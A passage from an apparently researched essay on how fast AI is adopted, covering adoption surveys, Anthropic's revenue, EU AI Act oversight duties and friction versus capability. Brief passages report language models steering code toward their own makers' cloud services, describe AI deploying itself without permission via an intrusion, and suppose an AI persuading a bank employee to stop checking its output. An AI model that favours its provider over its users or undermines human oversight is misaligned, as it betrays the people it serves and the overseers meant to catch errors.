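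An agent's choices can also favour its maker. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models linked to companies that also sell cloud or AI services with three models that had no such links. Each model wrote code that needed an outside service. Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the unlinked models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents on larger projects, the largest gap was 39.2 points.

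Early choices also tended to carry over to unrelated tasks. For one model, 90.3% of later files used the same company's services as the first file. A firm that lets an agent choose its cloud services may therefore find it expensive to change supplier later. Catal and colleagues' results are a good reason for purchasing departments to review what agents choose, but each review would restore some of the delay that delegation removed.

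### AI developers as their own customers

AI developers can avoid outside buyers by using their systems themselves, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos Preview before its release. AI Futures' scenario relies heavily on such internal use, but a developer still has to decide whether to let its staff use a system. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can decide against it, even when this delays its own work.

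A developer could go further and sell what its AI produces instead of the AI. A drug company might take years to adopt AI in its laboratories but buy a promising protein in weeks. The sale would avoid the drug company's decision about AI, but the protein would still need clinical trials and the regulator's approval. Krier's imagined cure for Alzheimer's disease would face the same limits.

AI could also spread without anyone's permission. Krueger writes in *The real AI deploys itself* that deployment might happen through the AI's "own volition", although his argument does not depend on this. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face removes the human decision completely, but it is not routine productive use, and the victim will try to end it.

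### Lobbying for different rules

Changing a law could save more time than persuading any single buyer, because a law applies to every buyer at once. Krueger expects AI lobbyists. He also thinks millions of coordinated AI systems could quickly shift what society considers normal, which would make it easier to win politicians' consent.

The petition experiments offer some indirect support, since AI got members of the public to act. But politicians may give petitions and letters less weight once AI makes them easy to produce, as employers on Freelancer.com did with written proposals. Opponents can use AI too, and a legislator who receives excellent briefs from both sides has more to read and may take longer to decide.

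AI can influence policy without lobbying anyone if officials ask it for advice. AI Futures cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites reports in April 2025 that AI had plausibly helped set American tariffs, because the tariff calculation matched what four popular models recommended when asked. The government denied this. Even if the reports were right, an official would still have chosen to ask AI, and a president would have chosen to act on the answer. The case also differs from the one Krueger describes, in which a company uses AI to loosen the rules on its own products.

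### Laws that keep people in charge

The European Union's AI Act contains one of the clearest legal obstacles to removing people. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and those in some medical devices.

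The EU has postponed these duties by 12 to 16 months. They were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Legislators can evidently relax deadlines without superhuman lobbying. A company that buys a system in 2026 may still want one that will comply.

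Article 14 generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each output. The main exception is identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Article does not cover most office software or the purchases an AI agent might make, so an AI could choose a company's accounting package without triggering it.

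Where the duty does apply, it limits how much time AI can save after installation. Suppose a bank employee spends 20 minutes on a loan application without AI and 5 minutes checking the AI's answer. The bank can process at most four times as many applications with the same staff, however fast the AI becomes. It could cut the check to 30 seconds, but then the employee might approve whatever appeared on the screen. To prevent this, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI, but it sets no minimum time for a check.

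Krier writes that the contested and uneven way institutions adapt is often "a feature, not a bug". Oversight duties are a good example, since their purpose is to keep a person able to say no. An AI that helped the bank comply faster would shorten the lag without defeating that purpose, but one that persuaded the employee to stop checking would defeat it.

Liability covers more uses than Article 14 because it can apply to any use that causes harm. A hospital that might have to pay for an AI's mistake will want to approve the system first, even if no law requires a person to oversee it. A guarantee from the developer could make the hospital less cautious, but it would also give the developer more reason to limit what its system may do there.

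## What adoption figures from 2023 to 2026 show

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter in the United States to more than three-quarters across several countries. They differ mainly because researchers surveyed different people and defined use differently. The estimates help to show how far AI had spread and, less clearly, what was holding it back, but none of them measures the deployment lag.

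### What each survey counts

The US Census Bureau has the longest regular record. In September 2023 it began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025. EIG, a Washington think tank, notes that this wording left out uses such as writing marketing material or organising accounts. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and this change, rather than growth in adoption, raised the share to about 17%.

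Under the wider wording, the share of firms answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). An executive order then led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share answering yes slipped to 24.2%, while the share that did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the dip is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI.

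The Census Bureau gives every firm equal weight, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a national supermarket chain. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

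A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put AI adoption at 78% in November 2025, weighted by employment, compared with the Census Bureau's 18%. Allen thinks differences in sampling and firm size explain a considerable share of the gap, but weighting the Bureau's answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. Executives may know more about their firms' AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, and Allen adds that they may also feel pressure to report using it.

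According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. This figure is based on payment records from Ramp, a payment card company whose customers include an unusually large number of technology firms.

| Who, and when | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, September 2025 | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 10% |
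| American firms, early October 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Firms on Ramp's platform, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product | More than 50% |
| American executives, November 2025 | Their firm uses AI (weighted by employment) | 78% |
| American workers, November 2025 | Use generative AI at work | 41% |
| American workers, November 2025 | Used it at work every day in the past week | 12% |

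Measures of how intensively people use AI are much lower. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) describes an October revision with nearly 9,000 respondents in seven countries. In the revision, 78% of firms used AI, though adding countries may account for some of the rise. Executives credited AI with raising annual productivity growth by only about 0.2%.

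McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) shows a similar gap between use and results. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they had moved beyond trials of AI agents and were extending their use, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before, even though 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Employees may be spending the time they save on work that does not increase profit. The wider use of agents may also be too recent to have affected a year's accounts.

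Firms seem better at predicting their use of AI than its effects. Around the end of 2025, the Census survey implied that 22% of firms would be using AI within six months, and the actual share in early summer 2026 was about 21%. But 32% of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, and only about half that share reported in 2026 that it had. This is a reason to be cautious about the forecast by executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

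### Why revenue grew faster than the share of firms using AI

Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than any of these shares. It was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Over roughly the past year, the share of American firms using AI has grown by a factor of only 1.4.

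The revenue figures come from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Interim figures in such filings are usually unaudited, but they are more reliable than the earlier leaks because a company can face lawsuits over false statements to investors. The filing confirmed a series of earlier Reuters reports, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

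Many reports about AI companies give a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's filings imply revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a run rate of $68 billion, but its revenue over the previous 12 months was about $35 billion.

Revenue can grow much faster than the number of customers because

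revenue = number of customers × average revenue per customer.

Suppose 18 out of 100 firms use AI and each spends $1,000 a year on it. A year later, those 18 each spend $9,000, and seven more firms have started at $1,000 each. Total spending has grown more than ninefold, from $18,000 to $169,000, while the share of firms using AI has gone from 18% to 25%.

Something like this happened at Anthropic. Sacra, a technology research firm, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. If total revenue grew 13-fold over a similar period, increased spending by those customers accounted for about two-thirds of the growth. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not cover exactly the same months.

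The spending was also concentrated. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue over the 12 months to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Spending averaged about $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were among those large customers. For companies with billions of dollars in revenue, $100,000 is a small purchase, and a single department could make it. The decision stage was therefore largely over at these companies, at least for a first purchase, but integration could still take years.

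The rise in revenue is much better evidence about organisations that have already decided to use AI than about how long others take to decide. Organisations that already use AI can expand their use quickly, since a team with access to agents can often give them more work without another round of procurement. Spending can also rise without benefiting the customer, because a company pays for the text an agent processes even when the agent accomplishes nothing. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it, so spending cannot keep multiplying at this rate in every firm.

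Part of Anthropic's 13-fold growth may also be business taken from other AI companies, so the figure is not an estimate of growth across the whole industry.

### Whether AI is spreading unusually fast

Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate over the speed of diffusion "surreal" because the two sides disagree about the present as much as the future. They object to the chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users partly because of the companies it uses for comparison. AI as Normal Technology notes that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were useful only once other people had joined, that Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and that Netflix required a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT in their early days, and Threads was still something of a disappointment.

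Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI can seem to spread faster than earlier technologies even if it does not. Most people heard about the internet years before they could afford it at home, so they had time to learn about it from friends or at work. New AI capabilities become available to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, although they usually decide not to.

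The Census figures can be read as showing either faster or slower growth in AI adoption. Under the survey question's old wording, the share of firms using AI rose by about 3 percentage points a year between September 2023 and September 2025. Under the new wording, it rose by about 8 points a year. But in proportional terms, growth slowed from about 64% a year to 49%. Both patterns fit the early part of an S-curve, and the change of question makes it impossible to tell how much the pace changed.

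If use on the wider wording follows a standard S-curve and every firm eventually adopts AI, the rate of increase from November 2025 to October 2026 implies that half of American firms will be using it around the end of 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release. This is a rough extrapolation from less than a year of data, but it puts AI among the faster technologies in the historical record. The share includes firms that used AI only once in two weeks to write an advertisement, so half of firms would reach routine productive use later.

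More workers used generative AI, but they didn't use it much more often. In the year to November 2025, the share of American workers using it at work grew by 31% and the share using it daily grew by 32%, according to Allen. About 29% of users were daily users at both the start and end of that year. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that access spreads faster than reliance. It is also consistent with Anthropic's rapid revenue growth if a fairly small group, probably including many programmers, accounts for most of the increase in heavy use.

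Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of under 1% for daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models is also out of date, because it predates the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. They acknowledge that use of thinking models rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use one. Until then, users had to pick the model themselves. Much of what looked like slow diffusion was therefore a product flaw, which OpenAI could fix by choosing for users. Developers cannot so easily remove most obstacles inside organisations, but the episode shows that low use does not always reflect deep-rooted human habits.

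### Friction or missing capability

Adoption may be low because firms have not yet arranged for AI to do a job it can already do, or because AI is not good enough at it. Patel favours the second explanation for work outside coding. Distinguishing between the two requires comparisons in which either the friction of adopting AI or its capability stays roughly the same.

Comparing coding with hospital work does little to show whether AI's ability or friction matters more to adoption, because the two fields differ in both. Coding agents have spread quickly, and 31% of McKinsey's respondents at large organisations said they were scaling them. But AI is unusually good at coding, and coding also involves unusually little friction.

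Comparisons between sectors are more informative. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the shares for early May 2026:

| Sector | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| All sectors | 19.8% |
| Retail | About 14% |

Regulation does not seem to be the main obstacle to adoption. Finance was not well behind retail, and health care was slightly ahead of the national average in early October, with 27.6% of businesses using AI compared with 24.6%, according to Kent Applied. The type of work seems to matter more. Allen suggests that AI is most common in cognitive and analytical work, where current models are most useful. Within health care, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, which have more paperwork relative to physical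 care.

These figures cover any business function, however, so a bank counts as a user even if only its marketing department uses AI. Regulation could have little effect on a firm's first use while still preventing AI from taking over its most important work. In the English hospitals that bought AI for chest scans, for example, radiologists still had to assess every scan themselves.

When the Census Bureau started asking about AI use in any function instead of production alone, measured use in manufacturing rose by 159%, or 7.5 percentage points. This implies a rise from about 5% of manufacturers to 12%, so roughly three in five of those using AI were not using it in production. Management and purchasing rules are much the same across a single firm, so they cannot easily explain why manufacturers adopted AI in the office before the factory floor. One plausible reason is that AI is less capable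 at physical work, but another is the time and expense of changing machinery. In professional services, where the product is often a document, the new wording raised measured use by only 47%.

Willison's analysis of the Census data found that 23.3% of firms with one to four employees were using AI in the latest average, compared with 40.7% of firms with at least 250. If procurement were the main obstacle to AI, the smallest firms should be far ahead of the largest, because they have so little of it. Either owner of a two-person picture-framing shop, for example, could start using a chatbot today without a security review or a committee.

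Large firms have a statistical advantage in this comparison, because one employee's use of AI can be enough for the whole firm to count as a user. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of using AI in a way that the firm would report. A firm of 300 people would then count as a user 95% of the time, and a two-person shop only 2% of the time. The actual gap is much smaller, so people in tiny firms may well be using AI more than people in large ones. Still, more than three-quarters of the smallest firms did not report using AI, although hardly anyone could have stopped them. The picture framers may have found little use for AI, or never had time to learn it.

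Among keener small firms, most used AI but few had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 people who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme for small-business owners. In August 2026, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it. Internal rules were rarely the obstacle, since 74% of the firms using AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Among all respondents, 77% said they would benefit from more training and resources. This looks like the shortage of expert help that Krueger thinks AI could end, but some owners may blame their own lack of training when the model can't do the job.

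Comparing departments that use the same models is another way to hold friction roughly constant. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* did this for the replacement of GPT-5.5 by GPT-5.6. It used GDPval, a test of realistic job tasks, to measure how much the new model improved on the work of each of 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing. It then compared those improvements with the growth in the share of each department's requests that went to OpenAI's frontier models, the large reasoning models intended for harder work. The correlation was 0.34, so improvements in capability were associated with about 12% of the variation in growth.

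This correlation is weak evidence that capability drives use, because with only 19 departments, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about one time in seven. It is also weak evidence for friction, because a test can easily fail to measure what a department needs from a model, which would lower the correlation even if only capability mattered.

Existing customers seem to respond quickly to the quality of a model. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only about 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' models, though he also mentions concerns about how the company retained customers' data. If he is right, capability can affect spending within months once an organisation has learned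 to use AI. But switching suppliers is much easier than adopting AI for the first time, so this does not show that a better model would persuade the picture framers to start using AI.

The comparisons favour missing capability as an explanation for where firms first use AI, but lean more towards friction as an explanation for the gap between first use and full integration. That gap could also arise because a model is too weak to do more than help an owner with letters. The most useful test would give the same firms better models, leave their procedures unchanged, and measure how much of the remaining work they then handed over.

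### Whether the lag has become shorter

Measuring whether the deployment lag is shrinking would require recording when a developer first demonstrated each generation of models and when a fixed share of organisations, perhaps half, were using it routinely. If the share were half, the time between the two dates would be the median adopter's lag. No public data set records both dates for successive generations of AI models.

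Even good records might not give a simple answer, because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in early September. If more than half of OpenAI's customers never used GPT-5.6 before moving to GPT-6, the median lag for GPT-5.6 could never be calculated. A better measure would be the time until half of organisations routinely used a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6, whoever made it.

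OpenAI's own data come closest. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, the average active business user's weekly requests to frontier models rose 3.5-fold, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. The share of requests going to frontier models therefore grew about 2.5-fold. Business users were clearly moving towards more capable models, the opposite of what one would expect if most were content with old ones. But the figures combine all three releases, so they cannot show whether customers took up GPT-6 faster than GPT-5.5. They also don't show whether the work was routine or productive. OpenAI has an interest in showing strong demand for its most expensive models.

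Even if the lag had shortened, it would be hard to tell whether automated research was the cause. That would require knowing how long each model spent in development after its first demonstration, and how much AI had shortened that period. Developers have published estimates of how much faster their staff work with AI, but not a series of these development times.

Automated selling should be easier to recognise, because small organisations would be catching up with large ones if AI were winning over customers too small for a human salesperson. Instead, the gap widened up to the middle of 2026. Among McKinsey's respondents, the share scaling agents stayed at 22% in organisations with revenue below $1 billion while it rose from 27% to 40% in larger ones. The Census Bureau found that use increased between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not change significantly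 among smaller ones. Anthropic's growth also came mostly from existing customers. AI may have helped to sell to some of them, but there is no sign in these figures that it had opened up the market that human salespeople neglect.

The clearest sign that AI has removed a step from the adoption process comes from firms that decided not to buy software they could build themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Tinkoff and colleagues do not report how long these replacements took to reach routine use, and some may never have reached it. If they did so sooner than the purchased versions would have, coding agents shortened the lag for those firms without a vendor having to persuade them to buy.
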